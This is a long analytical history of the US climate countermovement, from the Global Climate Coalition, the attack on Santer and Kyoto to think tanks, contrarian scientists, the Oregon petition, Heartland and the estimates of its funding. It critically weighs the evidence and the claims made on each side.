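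The draft came to light through lawsuits that car dealers had brought against state limits on vehicle emissions. Andrew Revkin reported on it in a front-page *New York Times* article in April 2009 and contrasted it with a public backgrounder in which the coalition had called the role of greenhouse gases "not well understood". The paper added a correction eight days later. According to SEJournal, Revkin had overlooked a later version of the backgrounder, which the coalition distributed in 1998 and which had existed in some form as early as 1995. In that version, the coalition accepted that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming and said that scientists disagreed about how much and how fast. Revkin called the mistake his worst in 26 years but pointed out that the later version still left out the draft's criticism of the contrarians.

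Some accounts of the primer also overstate it. Brulle writes that the coalition's scientists had told it that human-driven climate change was an established fact. But the passages quoted above describe only the basic mechanism and the potential effect of emissions, and elsewhere in the draft Bernstein stressed how much was still uncertain. A member could have agreed with all of it and still doubted that the human influence was visible yet.

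Even so, the deleted pages are unusually good evidence for the knowledge test, because the members of one committee had the passage in front of them and took it out, whereas the people who wrote Exxon's advertisements may never have seen its scientists' memos. The committee may have had an innocent reason, such as length, but that wouldn't explain why the coalition continued to recommend scientists whose theories its own expert had examined and rejected. According to the Climate Investigations Center, the coalition was still stressing natural causes in 1999.

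### The attack on Benjamin Santer

Chapter 8 of the IPCC's second report addressed whether scientists could detect a change in the climate and attribute it to humans. The coalition's case depended on this question. Benjamin Santer, an atmospheric scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the chapter's lead author. In late November 1995, delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to discuss a draft dated October 9. Saudi Arabia led the opposition to the chapter. Schneider, who was there, recalled that the Saudi delegates often objected soon after receiving notes from the Global Climate Coalition's representative.

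The meeting accepted the chapter on the understanding that its authors would revise it in light of the discussion, as the US government had requested in writing. Santer made the changes in early December, responding to the reviewers' comments and removing a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. John Houghton, a co-chairman of the working group, had authorized the changes, and the full IPCC accepted the revised report in Rome later that month.

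In the spring of 1996 the coalition compared the October draft with the published chapter and sent reporters and congressional offices a nine-page paper accusing the panel of "scientific cleansing". The Global Climate Coalition's *The IPCC* (1996) charged that somebody had deleted substantial material on the uncertainties after governments had accepted the text. The trade paper *Energy Daily* ran the story on May 22. On June 12 the *Wall Street Journal* ran *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz, 1996), an opinion piece by Frederick Seitz, the physicist who chaired the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank. Seitz wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process" and held Santer responsible. He had not been in Madrid and had not contacted Santer before publishing.

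The accusation concerned both procedure and content. On procedure, Santer and 40 colleagues replied that IPCC rules had required the changes. Edwards and Schneider found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. Schneider was not neutral, since he had taken part in the Madrid talks and signed Santer's letter, but this finding went slightly against his own side. It left the critics a technical point, but none of the governments represented in Madrid ever raised it, although they had the right to complain if somebody had altered a text without their knowledge.

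Seitz quoted real sentences that had been removed from the chapter. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, still maintains in *Hot Politics* that the deletions were "more than minor clarifications". An editorial in *Nature* called the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but acknowledged that the edits might have subtly shifted the chapter toward the report's conclusions. However, the October draft and the published chapter both concluded, in the same words, that the results "point towards a human influence on climate". About a fifth of the published chapter still dealt with uncertainties. In an email on June 3, Santer (1996) wrote that he had "fought very hard" to include the sections on uncertainties when colleagues wanted to drop them because other chapters covered similar ground.

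The charge of fraud therefore fails, but the critics had found a real weakness in the IPCC's rules, and Edwards and Schneider urged the panel to fix it. The coalition's spokesman, Donald Rheem, said that it did not oppose the report's conclusions and objected only to edits that made them sound more certain, although six months earlier its bulletin had said there was no credible evidence of a human influence on climate.

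The attempt to stop the report failed quickly. On July 17 Tim Wirth, the State Department official in charge of the negotiations, told delegates in Geneva that the United States took the report very seriously and would now support a binding target. An IPCC official whom Brulle interviewed called the coalition's effort "totally ineffective".

The accusation did more damage in the newspapers. The *Wall Street Journal* printed Santer's reply without the names of his 40 co-signers and cut more than half of a letter from the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, and his colleagues, including the part that explained the review process. The American Meteorological Society and UCAR, two leading bodies of American atmospheric scientists, published both letters in full in *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996). In July the physicist Fred Singer repeated in the *Journal* that somebody had tampered with the report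 for political purposes. *The Relentless Attack on Climate Scientist Ben Santer* describes how business papers and think tanks spread the accusation, which is still easy to find online. Santer spent most of that summer answering it instead of doing research. He wrote in a letter to the *Journal* on July 23 that the attacks had also affected "the well-being of my family".

### Byrd-Hagel, Kyoto and the question of credit

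Once the Clinton administration supported binding limits, the coalition turned to the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. O'Keefe said the coalition met weekly with members of Congress. It also helped Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, gather votes for a resolution against signing any agreement that committed rich countries to cuts without also committing developing countries, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 in July 1997. The resolution had no legal force, but it signaled to other governments that the Senate would probably reject the kind of treaty they were negotiating.

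In September 1997 the coalition and several trade associations formed the Global Climate Information Project, which spent $13 million on an advertising campaign against the treaty. That was more than the coalition's recorded spending over its entire existence. The advertisements warned of higher gasoline prices and used the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". O'Keefe considered the campaign very successful in turning the public against the treaty. It can't have influenced the Senate vote, which had taken place two months earlier, and it didn't stop the administration from agreeing to the Kyoto Protocol that December. The protocol required developed countries to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2012 and set no limits for developing countries.

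The Senate's unanimous vote suggests that many senators needed little persuading from the coalition. Byrd represented a coal-mining state and had defended its mines for decades. The United Mine Workers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, objected to a treaty that exempted developing countries because they expected their members to lose jobs, and Democrats had reason to listen to them. Senators who wanted action on climate change, including John Kerry of Massachusetts, also voted for the resolution, which they could do because it set conditions for a treaty and did not address the science. A senator could accept everything in Chapter 8 and still vote yes, which limits how much of the vote can be credited to the coalition's attacks on climate science.

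There is a better case that the coalition helped shape the terms of the vote. The resolution's two conditions closely match two of the arguments it had been making to Congress since 1990. In Rio it had also called for developing countries to make cuts at the same time as rich ones, which Brulle describes as a way to rule out binding limits, because developing countries would never agree. But the argument for equal treatment was an obvious one, and the unions made it for their own reasons.

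When the coalition and the Information Project tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, most companies thought the Senate's resolution and Republican majority were enough protection. One coalition official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there for it". The Clinton administration never submitted the protocol for ratification. It had failed to bring developing countries into an emissions trading system at talks in Buenos Aires that November, and the Lewinsky scandal had used up much of its political strength. President George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol in March 2001.

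In June 2001, State Department staff wrote talking points for an official's meeting with the coalition. She was to say that Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". Historians of the coalition often quote this line, which shows that the administration regarded the group as an ally worth thanking. It is weaker evidence of influence, because officials routinely flatter the lobbyists they meet. E. Bruce Harrison's firm also boasted, in promotional material for its own services, that the coalition had "successfully turned the tide on press coverage" and had influenced the 1993 climate plan.

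Brulle lists the coalition among several organizations that worked to block climate policy, and he correctly notes that the federal government imposed no limits on carbon emissions while the coalition existed. But the government imposed none in the years just after it closed either. The evidence suggests that the coalition gave opponents of Kyoto better organization and more arguments, and it may have lengthened the delay, but the Senate would very probably have refused the treaty without it.

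### The members leave

BP left in October 1996, four months after the attack on Santer. The company said that the time to consider climate policy was when "the possibility cannot be discounted", and that this time had come. Eight more companies had left by 2000. The nine were five oil companies, two carmakers, a chemical manufacturer and a utility. Shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action added to the pressure to leave. The association of foreign carmakers also considered leaving, and one of its internal papers summed up the coalition's message as "no scientific basis for global warming". The coalition's later publications were more careful than that.

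Ford left in 1999 and later wrote that it had questioned the science in the early 1990s and then "started listening". The coalition blamed Ford's exit on "a campaign of misinformation by fringe environmental groups". A coalition official told Brulle that many companies lost interest after Kyoto because they were sure the Senate would never ratify the treaty. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that no longer needed the coalition had little reason to keep sharing its bad publicity.

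In March 2000 the coalition reorganized as a group of trade associations only, so individual companies no longer had to appear on its membership list. It became inactive in the summer of 2001 and announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded. It said on its website that the industry voice on climate change had served its purpose by contributing to a new national approach to global warming.

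## Think tanks and contrarian scientists, 1984 to 2015

William O'Keefe, who ran the Global Climate Coalition in its last years, later became chief executive of the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank near Washington. Think tanks publish policy studies and promote them to politicians and journalists, usually as tax-exempt nonprofits. The Marshall Institute had disputed climate science since 1989 and could do so in ways a trade association could not.

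Listeners discount what a trade association says because it speaks for its members, but a think tank looks independent even when some of its donors have a stake in its conclusions. Paul Driessen, a senior fellow at the Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow, wrote openly about this service to business. Mother Jones' *Some Like It Hot* quotes him as writing that such groups could "present credible independent voices on a host of issues".

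Conservative think tanks also had an audience that shared their principles. An oil company that opposed emission limits was defending its profits, but the Cato Institute or the Heritage Foundation could oppose the same limits in the name of free markets and small government. The think tanks had no customers to offend, so the pressure that drove BP and Ford out of the coalition had little effect on them. Publishing was their main business, and Cato and the American Enterprise Institute had their own presses and could publish a book about climate science without sending it to a scientific reviewer.

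### The Marshall Institute and its physicists

Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg founded the Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seeds of doubt against climate science* (2010). All three had been near the top of American science. Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. Nierenberg had worked on the atomic bomb and directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Jastrow had spent much of his career at the NASA institute that James Hansen later led. A fourth physicist, Fred Singer, had been a fellow at the Heritage Foundation in the early 1980s. In 1990 he started the Science and Environmental Policy Project, and Seitz chaired its board.

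As the Cold War ended, the institute turned to the environment. Its first climate report, by Nierenberg, attributed the recent warming to the sun. The report helped officials in the new George H.W. Bush administration who opposed regulation, although Bush still signed the UN climate treaty in 1992. The solar explanation was a reasonable hypothesis in 1989, but it became much harder to defend as the satellite record of the sun's output, which began in the late 1970s, grew longer and showed no upward trend that could account for the warming.

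Singer's writing on the ozone layer is a clearer case of someone continuing an argument after the evidence no longer supported it. The dispute was whether chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) traces his claims over eight years. In April 1987 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the ozone losses were "localized and temporary" and that nobody had proved CFCs were responsible. Oreskes and Conway concede that the proof was not yet complete. In 1988 he argued that a natural cooling of the upper atmosphere had caused the ozone hole, citing a paper by the atmospheric scientist V. Ramanathan. But Ramanathan had attributed the cooling to gases that humans were emitting. A year later, in *National Review*, Singer suggested that scientists wanted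 to ban CFCs partly for the grants and press conferences.

Singer and others also proposed that volcanoes supplied the chlorine. The chemist Sherwood Rowland answered in 1993 that research groups had found CFCs in thousands of stratospheric air samples. The 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico had raised stratospheric hydrogen chloride by less than 10 percent, and the much larger eruption of Pinatubo in 1991 had raised it by even less, but the level had climbed steadily in the nine years between them. Singer meets the fixed-claims test on ozone. He still wrote in March 1994 that stratospheric chlorine came mostly from natural sources, and in September 1995 he told a House subcommittee that there was "no scientific consensus on ozone depletion". A few weeks later Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for explaining ozone depletion.

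After leaving the Academy, Seitz directed biomedical research for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In a 1994 paper for the Marshall Institute, he questioned the danger from CFCs and wrote that there was "no good scientific evidence" that secondhand smoke was truly dangerous under normal circumstances. Two years later he led the newspaper attack on Benjamin Santer. Singer's group also disputed the risks of secondhand smoke. Some of the same people were therefore involved in the disputes over tobacco, ozone and climate, but the link to tobacco is mainly through Seitz and Singer. Nierenberg and Jastrow came to climate from weapons research and space science.

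### The 1998 communications plan

In April 1998, four months after governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute sent a draft plan to the people who had devised it at a workshop the previous week. *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) lists 13 contributors from 12 organizations. Exxon, Chevron, the Southern Company and the Petroleum Institute represented industry. Most of the others came from advocacy groups and think tanks, including Jeffrey Salmon of the Marshall Institute and Myron Ebell of Frontiers of Freedom. Steve Milloy represented The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which a public relations firm had set up for Philip Morris in 1993 to fight rules on secondhand smoke. SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)* notes that the involvement of one listed contributor, Candace Crandall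 of Singer's group, was later disputed.

The planners thought industry had been making the wrong argument. Opponents of the treaty had talked mainly about its cost, which made the United States seem to care more about its own lifestyle than about the rest of the world. The planners reasoned that if the public doubted the science, American negotiators would have no reason to make concessions. A survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" encouraged them. When the pollsters told people that some scientists saw too little evidence of long-term climate change caused by humans, 58 percent said they were more likely to oppose the treaty.

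Under the heading "Victory Will Be Achieved When", the plan set out five conditions, none of which required a new finding about the climate. Average citizens and the media would recognize uncertainties in climate science, and media coverage would show "balance". Industry leaders would understand the uncertainties well enough to be better ambassadors. People who promoted the treaty on the basis of existing science would appear out of touch with reality.

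The planners wanted to recruit and train five scientists without a long history in the debate, brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets, and persuade a television journalist such as John Stossel to report on the treaty's science. They also wanted to open a Global Climate Science Data Center in Washington, staffed at first by people on loan from companies and associations, that would be "a sound scientific alternative to the IPCC". Materials for schools would "begin to erect a barrier" against later measures like Kyoto. The data center would cost $5 million over at least two years, the media program $600,000 plus advertising, and the outreach to officials and schools $300,000. Trade associations and their members would supply the money, but a nonprofit would distribute it, which would have made the donors less visible to the public. The candidates for that role were five advocacy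 groups and think tanks, among them the Marshall Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

Somebody leaked the draft to an environmental group, which gave it to the *New York Times*. On April 27 a member of the House attacked the oil companies over it on the floor (Congressional Record, 1998). The draft still needed a "plan champion" to approach funders, and no public evidence shows that the companies ever approved it or paid for the data center. Several of its tactics appeared in later years, but most of them were not new. Think tanks were already holding press conferences, running radio advertisements and offering scientists to reporters in 1997, so later examples are weak evidence that anyone carried out this particular plan. The draft is good evidence of what officials of Exxon, Chevron and the Petroleum Institute were prepared to propose.

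In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Geoffrey Supran described the plan's architects as companies, a trade association and "numerous front groups". "Front group" fits Milloy's coalition but fits the Marshall Institute less well, because its founders started it for their own reasons and under their own names.

### Counting documents, witnesses and books

In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (2000), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analyzed 224 documents that 14 conservative think tanks produced or circulated between 1990 and 1997. They found three main claims: the evidence for warming was weak or wrong, warming would do more good than harm if it came, and the proposed policies would do more harm than good. The claims did not depend on one another, so an advocate who lost the argument over the first could still make the others.

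In *Defeating Kyoto*, McCright and Dunlap (2003) then examined five prominent American contrarian scientists: Singer, Patrick Michaels, Richard Lindzen, the astrophysicist Sallie Baliunas and the climatologist Robert Balling. All except Balling had a formal post with at least one think tank, such as a fellowship or a seat on an advisory board. The five wrote 20 of the 224 documents, and 62 of the other 204 cited at least one of them as an expert. The think tanks reprinted their opinion articles and commissioned books and speeches from them, but circulated none of their peer-reviewed climate papers.

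Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994, which gave them the power to call hearings and choose most of the witnesses. The next year, Representative Dana Rohrabacher's subcommittee held hearings on whether politics had corrupted the science of ozone, climate and dioxins. Lynn Rivers, a Michigan Democrat, asked Republican John Doolittle which peer-reviewed papers he had consulted. Doolittle named Singer as a source and declined to get into "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents".

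To see whether the change of majority helped the contrarians, McCright and Dunlap counted 287 testimonies at 37 congressional hearings on global warming from 1990 to 1997. From 1995 on, the five contrarians testified about as often as all the other natural scientists who were neither government administrators nor representatives of environmental groups. This parity came mostly from a drop in testimonies by mainstream scientists, from 34 in 1992 to one in 1997. The five contrarians gave seven testimonies from 1990 to 1994 and six from 1995 to 1997, a rise from 1.4 to 2 a year. In 1997 industry representatives and their allies gave 14 of the 26 testimonies, but only one of those 14 came from a contrarian scientist.

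McCright and Dunlap searched seven large newspapers for global warming articles that cited any of the five contrarians or any of five eminent mainstream scientists, including Hansen and Santer. In 1990 the mainstream group appeared in 33 articles and the contrarians in ten. By 1994 the numbers had dropped to five and one. In 1996 and 1997 the two groups were about equal, so a reporter looking for a quotation was about as likely to choose one of these contrarians as one of the eminent mainstream scientists. The count leaves out all other scientists, so it doesn't measure what share of those quoted were contrarians. McCright and Dunlap blame the custom of giving both sides of a controversy, which helps whichever side has fewer experts.

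They conclude that the conservative movement played "a decisive role" in keeping the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. Their data support the narrower claim that the movement made a few scientists much more visible. They acknowledge that industry lobbying, weak support among Democrats and the slow pace of warming also mattered. They also note that in 1998 most Americans still believed warming was real and wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty.

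Dunlap and two other colleagues extended the work to books in 2008. They found 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that denied or played down environmental problems, and 130 of them (92 percent) were linked to a conservative think tank. Of these, 62 had an author affiliated with a think tank, 5 were published by a think tank's press, and 63 met both criteria. Only six such books came out in the 1970s and 14 in the 1980s, but the number grew about fivefold in the 1990s. The researchers suggest that conservatives needed a new opponent after the Soviet Union collapsed and found one at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. They also searched the websites of 50 conservative think tanks with an interest in the environment and found that 45 promoted such skepticism.

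The 92 percent figure shows a link between the books and think tanks but gives little indication of which came first. A think tank may have commissioned a book, or it may have offered a fellowship to someone who had already written one. *Climate Change Denial Books and Conservative Think Tanks*, a follow-up study of 108 books that reject human-caused warming, again found a strong link, though a weaker one for the growing number of self-published titles. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, four in ten such books since 2000 had authors outside the United States. By then, writers could arrive at this position and publish on it without a think tank's help.

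### The Oregon petition

In 1998 the chemist Arthur Robinson, who ran the small Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, mailed a petition against the Kyoto Protocol to scientists across the United States. It became the best-known list of dissenting scientists, and four of McCright and Dunlap's five contrarians signed it. Seitz wrote the covering letter and identified himself as a past president of the National Academy of Sciences. The mailing also included an article by Robinson, his son, Baliunas and her colleague Willie Soon, which was laid out to look like a paper from the Academy's journal, although no journal had published it. The Academy's council announced that it had nothing to do with the petition and that the petition did not reflect the conclusions of the Academy's expert reports.

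After a second drive in 2007, the organizers claimed 31,487 signatures. That number is probably close to accurate, although pranksters got a few false names onto the early lists. But it is misleading because anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific field could sign, including engineers and doctors. By the organizers' breakdown, about 10,100 signers had a background in engineering or general science, some 3,000 in medicine, and 39 in climatology. The organizers never said how many people had received the petition and thrown it away. If ten million Americans were eligible, about 0.3 percent signed.

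The wording made signing easier too. Signers agreed that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause "catastrophic heating" in the foreseeable future, so a scientist who expected moderate warming could sign without contradiction. In 2001 *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the roughly 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign, three did not remember it, one had died, and five did not reply. From this, the magazine estimated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition. They were a real minority, but a small part of the profession and far fewer than the 31,487 scientists claimed as signers.

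### The Heartland Institute

The Heartland Institute, founded in Chicago in 1984 and led by Joseph Bast until 2017, became the most active promoter of contrarian science after the Marshall Institute's founders had grown old. It had campaigned against tobacco regulation before it took up climate. In March 2008 it held its first International Conference on Climate Change in New York, with several hundred participants, and it has held many more since. The conferences gave contrarians panels, keynote speeches and awards like those of an academic field.

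Heartland also published the reports of the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), which Singer had started. They resembled the IPCC's reports in name and format, with lead authors, contributing authors, thousands of references and a summary for policymakers. The 2009 report had more than 800 pages and concluded that natural causes dominated recent warming. But governments and scientific bodies nominate the IPCC's hundreds of authors, and the panel publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The NIPCC had a few dozen contributors, and Heartland had known their general view in advance. In 2013 Heartland announced that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had endorsed the work by publishing a translation. The Academy denied this, and Heartland apologized.

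In February 2012 internal Heartland papers appeared on several websites. They showed payments to contrarian scientists, very large donations from one anonymous donor, and a plan for school lessons that would present the human influence on climate as a major controversy. A week later Peter Gleick, a hydrologist who headed the Pacific Institute in California, admitted that he had obtained most of the papers by writing to Heartland under the name of one of its board members. He had recently chaired a task force on scientific ethics for the American Geophysical Union. The most damaging language, including a phrase about dissuading teachers from teaching science, was in a strategy memo that did not come from that exchange. Gleick said it had reached him anonymously in the mail. Heartland called it a forgery, and nobody has established who wrote it. An account of Heartland should leave the memo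 out, since the budget and fundraising plan already cover the payments and the school project.

Heartland had the public's sympathy for about ten weeks, until it put up a billboard beside a Chicago expressway in May 2012. The billboard showed a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with mail bombs. The text read, "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" Heartland took it down within about a day, but Bast refused to apologize. The General Motors Foundation had already stopped its support after the leak. After the billboard, the drinks company Diageo, the insurer State Farm and other donors left, and the staff of Heartland's insurance project in Washington resigned and founded a separate think tank. Some of these donors had paid for work on other subjects and may never have read a climate report. Still, Heartland had been disputing climate science for years,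 and most of them left only after the billboard's insult.

### Willie Soon and the question of disclosure

Willie Soon worked at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, where he argued that changes in the sun explain most of the recent warming. The Smithsonian did not pay him a regular salary, so he funded his salary with outside grants. In February 2015 the *New York Times* reported on documents that Greenpeace had obtained under freedom of information law. They showed that fossil fuel interests had given more than $1.2 million for his work over about a decade, which he had not disclosed in at least 11 papers since 2008. In reports to his funders he had listed papers as "deliverables". ExxonMobil and the Southern Company were major funders. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Climate Deception Dossiers* (2015) includes ExxonMobil's grants to the Smithsonian for his research.

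Soon replied in a statement that Heartland released, saying that money had never motivated his research and that politically motivated groups were trying to silence him. He said he had followed what he understood to be normal practice in his field and would gladly disclose more if journals asked the same of authors on all sides. The last point has some merit, because disclosure rules differed between journals and the Smithsonian itself had signed an agreement not to name the Southern Company without its permission. But several of the journals did have rules that plainly covered such grants, and readers of a paper on the sun's role in warming would want to know that a coal-burning utility had helped pay for it.

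The missing disclosures do not show that the papers were wrong, and a paper can fail on its science even when its funding is disclosed. In 2003 Soon and Baliunas published a review of past climates in the journal *Climate Research* and acknowledged support from the American Petroleum Institute. They argued that the twentieth century was probably not unusually warm for the past thousand years. Several editors resigned over how the journal had handled the paper, and its publisher conceded that the evidence did not convincingly support the main claims.

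### Whether the contrarians believed it

When asked about money, contrarians have usually said that they held their views first and that those views attracted donors. O'Keefe told a newspaper in 2007 that "no self-respecting think tank would accept money to support preconceived notions". The dates at the Marshall Institute partly support him. ExxonMobil's recorded grants to it began in 1998, nine years after Nierenberg's report on the sun, and the institute kept its position for another seven years after the company withdrew in 2008. McCright and Dunlap saw the same pattern on a larger scale. After Kyoto, many corporations accepted that warming was real, but the conservative think tanks did not change their position. If they had been saying what corporations paid them to say, they should have softened when the corporations did.

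The founders' histories also suggest that they acted from conviction. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed Seitz and Nierenberg and concluded that they joined the backlash to defend their idea of science and modernity and of themselves as an elite of physicists (reproduced in Pielke 2008, *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen*). They had built their careers when physicists advised presidents and new technology looked like plain progress, and environmental science challenged both their influence and that view of technology. Such views could spread without payment. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, the physicist William Happer, who chaired the Marshall Institute's board, persuaded his Princeton colleague Robert Austin of his position in conversation.

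Other evidence fits this account less well. Matthew Crawford became the institute's executive director in 2001 and left after five months, complaining that it was "fonder of some facts than others". He later wrote in *Shop Class as Soulcraft* that his job had included making arguments about global warming that coincided with the positions of the oil companies that funded the institute. Crawford had reason to justify quitting, but he was describing his own work. Singer may have believed what he wrote about ozone, but that does not excuse citing Ramanathan's paper for nearly the opposite of what it said.

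Most of the prominent contrarians probably believed their main claims, so they fall outside the strict definition of manufactured doubt. Their sincerity does not exempt the companies, because Exxon and the Global Climate Coalition both had advice from their own experts that contradicted these scientists. The 1998 plan proposed to find scientists "whose research in this field supports our position" and to give them money, training and an audience. Such a plan can mislead the public without anyone lying. In any large field a few credentialed people will disagree with the majority, and a sponsor can choose them, make them as visible as everyone else combined, and give the public a false idea of how scientists are divided.

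The Marshall Institute closed in 2015. Happer and two others founded the CO2 Coalition the same year to continue the institute's climate work, with O'Keefe again as chief executive.

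## Who paid: tracing the money and the networks

Outsiders can trace part of the money behind groups like the Marshall Institute because American nonprofits file public annual returns with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A private foundation must list every grant it makes, with the recipient and the amount. A think tank must report how much it received in contributions, but the public copy of its return leaves out the donors' names. Researchers therefore collect foundations' returns, usually through a database, add up the grants to the groups they are studying, and compare the sum with the groups' total income.

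Much of the income can't be traced to a donor. The records don't show gifts of any size from individuals, or gifts that a company makes directly instead of through its foundation. They contain little information about what a grant was for, because foundations often give general support. The records also omit what companies spend on their own advertising and lobbying.

### The 2014 study and the billion-dollar headline

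Brulle's *Institutionalizing delay* (2014) was the first comprehensive attempt to trace the countermovement's funding. He listed 118 think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that he judged to be working against legal limits on carbon emissions. Only 91 had IRS records he could use. *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, a summary from Brulle's own university, Drexel, reports that he found 5,299 grants to these 91 groups from 140 foundations between 2003 and 2010, worth $558 million. The groups' combined income over the same eight years was about $7.2 billion, or just over $900 million a year.

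The *Guardian* reported the study in December 2013 under the headline "Conservative groups spend $1bn a year to fight action on climate change". The headline was wrong because Brulle's $900 million figure was the groups' income for all purposes, and groups such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute also work on taxes, health care and much else. Brulle had said this, and the university's summary repeated the caveat. The newspaper later changed the headline to "up to $1bn". Goldenberg likewise wrote in *Climate change denial funded by ‘dark money’*, a republished version, that the groups "may have spent up to $1bn a year". The new wording corrected very little, because "up to $1bn" would be true of any smaller sum.

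A better estimate needs the share of the money that went to climate work. Capital Research Center's *Climate Dollars*, a 2017 critique of the study, put it at 5 to 6 percent at most, using interviews with the groups, tax filings, annual reports, media mentions and counts of web pages. Applied to Brulle's average, that gives:

$900 million × 0.05 to 0.06 = $45 million to $54 million a year

This is about a twentieth of the headline figure. The Center also found that one organization on the list, a cooperative that sells electricity in rural Colorado, received more than 21 percent of the total income. About $190 million a year of the supposed spending on denial was therefore presumably mostly customers' payments for electricity.

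The Capital Research Center has an interest in the matter, since it is a conservative group on Brulle's list and discloses that it has received money from Exxon and from philanthropies connected to the Kochs. Its percentage covers only work on climate science, which excludes campaigns against climate policy that accepted or ignored the science. But Brulle himself later arrived at a similar figure by a different method.

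### The 2021 update

Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, began with 508 candidate organizations and kept the 128 that worked against climate action and were either 501(c)(3) charities or 501(c)(4) "social welfare" nonprofits. These groups received $9.77 billion in contributions from 2003 to 2018. The researchers could trace $2.65 billion of it, in 49,354 grants from 3,787 foundations. The other 74 percent came from donors they could not identify.

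To estimate how much went to climate work, they downloaded more than 615,000 documents from the groups' websites. They trained a topic model, a program that sorts texts by which words tend to occur together, on a sample of 20,000, then applied it to the rest. If a tenth of a group's documents in a given year were mainly about climate or energy, they assumed that a tenth of its spending went to those topics. This gave an average of $36 million a year, with a peak of $57 million in 2012. They describe this as about 8 percent of total funding, although $36 million is just under 6 percent of the $616 million they give for average yearly contributions. Either way, it is close to the critics' figure.

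The method is crude. A television advertisement costs far more than a web page but may leave no text behind. The model also classifies text by subject, not opinion, so a paper supporting a carbon tax counts as climate obstruction if it is on a listed group's website. This matters because the American Enterprise Institute, whose scholars argued for a carbon tax in 2007 according to the Capital Research Center, was one of the three largest recipients. Together with the Heritage Foundation and the Hoover Institution, it received nearly a third of all the traced grants. The $36 million estimate is accurate enough to rule out a total of $1 billion, but not to show how much any one group spent.

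The update is more reliable on where the traced money came from, which was mainly conservative foundations, as in Brulle's earlier work. The top 1 percent of funders, 37 foundations, gave 67 percent of that money. The largest included the Scaife, Bradley and Koch family foundations, which support many kinds of conservative causes. The ExxonMobil Foundation gave only 1 percent, according to *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?*, an article in Inside Philanthropy.

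Tracing the unidentified 74 percent of the money could change that conclusion. Drexel University called it "dark money", but the term properly means political spending by groups that need not disclose their donors, and some of this money could be ordinary small donations to charities. Brulle suspects large checks from a few rich people, but told Inside Philanthropy, "There's no way to prove it; we have no idea." These records also cannot confirm the *Guardian*'s 2013 report that conservative billionaires had displaced corporations as the main supporters, because a company's direct donations would not appear in them.

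### Donor-advised funds

The original donors behind some of the traced grants are also hidden, because the money came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at public charities. A donor pays into the account, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends who should receive the money. By then the money legally belongs to the charity, so the charity makes the grant in its own name. The public can see the charity and the recipient, but not the donor.

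Donors Trust and its affiliate Donors Capital Fund run such accounts for conservative donors. *Secret Funding Helped Build Vast Network of Climate Denial Thinktanks* (Goldenberg, 2013) reports that Donors Capital handled gifts of $1 million or more. The *Guardian* calculated that the two funds gave $118 million to 102 groups between 2002 and 2010. In Democracy Now!'s *The ATM for Climate Denial*, Goldenberg said the Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow relied on Donors Trust for about half its budget.

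Brulle found that around 2008 the ExxonMobil Foundation and the Koch foundations, which had been heavily involved from 2003 to 2007, stopped making traceable grants to the groups he was studying. Over the same period, Donors Trust grew until it supplied about a quarter of the traceable foundation money. Many readers concluded that Exxon and the Kochs had moved their giving to untraceable channels.

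ExxonMobil and the Koch brothers may have kept giving through Donors Trust, but the pattern would look the same if they had stopped and other people had taken over. ExxonMobil was under public pressure over its grants, which gave it a reason to stop as well as a reason to hide. Tax records offer a partial check, because a private foundation must list any payment to Donors Trust on its own return. Individuals and companies leave no such record, so only the fund's own books could settle the question. Physics Today's *Columbia Journalism Review affirms coverage of secretive climate denial funding network* quotes the *Guardian*'s claim that Donors Trust was outspending the Koch brothers six to one on blocking climate action. The uncertainty undermines that comparison, because nobody outside the fund knows whether some of its money came from the Kochs.

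The use of such a fund also does not show what, if anything, the donor wanted to hide. Whitney Ball, who ran Donors Trust, said that it promised donors their money would never go to liberal causes. That promise would appeal to someone worried about what a foundation might do after his death, but the fund would equally suit someone with coal shares who did not want his name on a climate report.

In the 2021 data, the two funds account for 13.7 percent of the traced grants, or nearly 4 percent of all contributions. Another 74 percent of contributions came from unidentified sources, so the original donor is unknown for more than three-quarters of the money. Outsiders therefore can't apply the money test to most of the countermovement's nonprofits.

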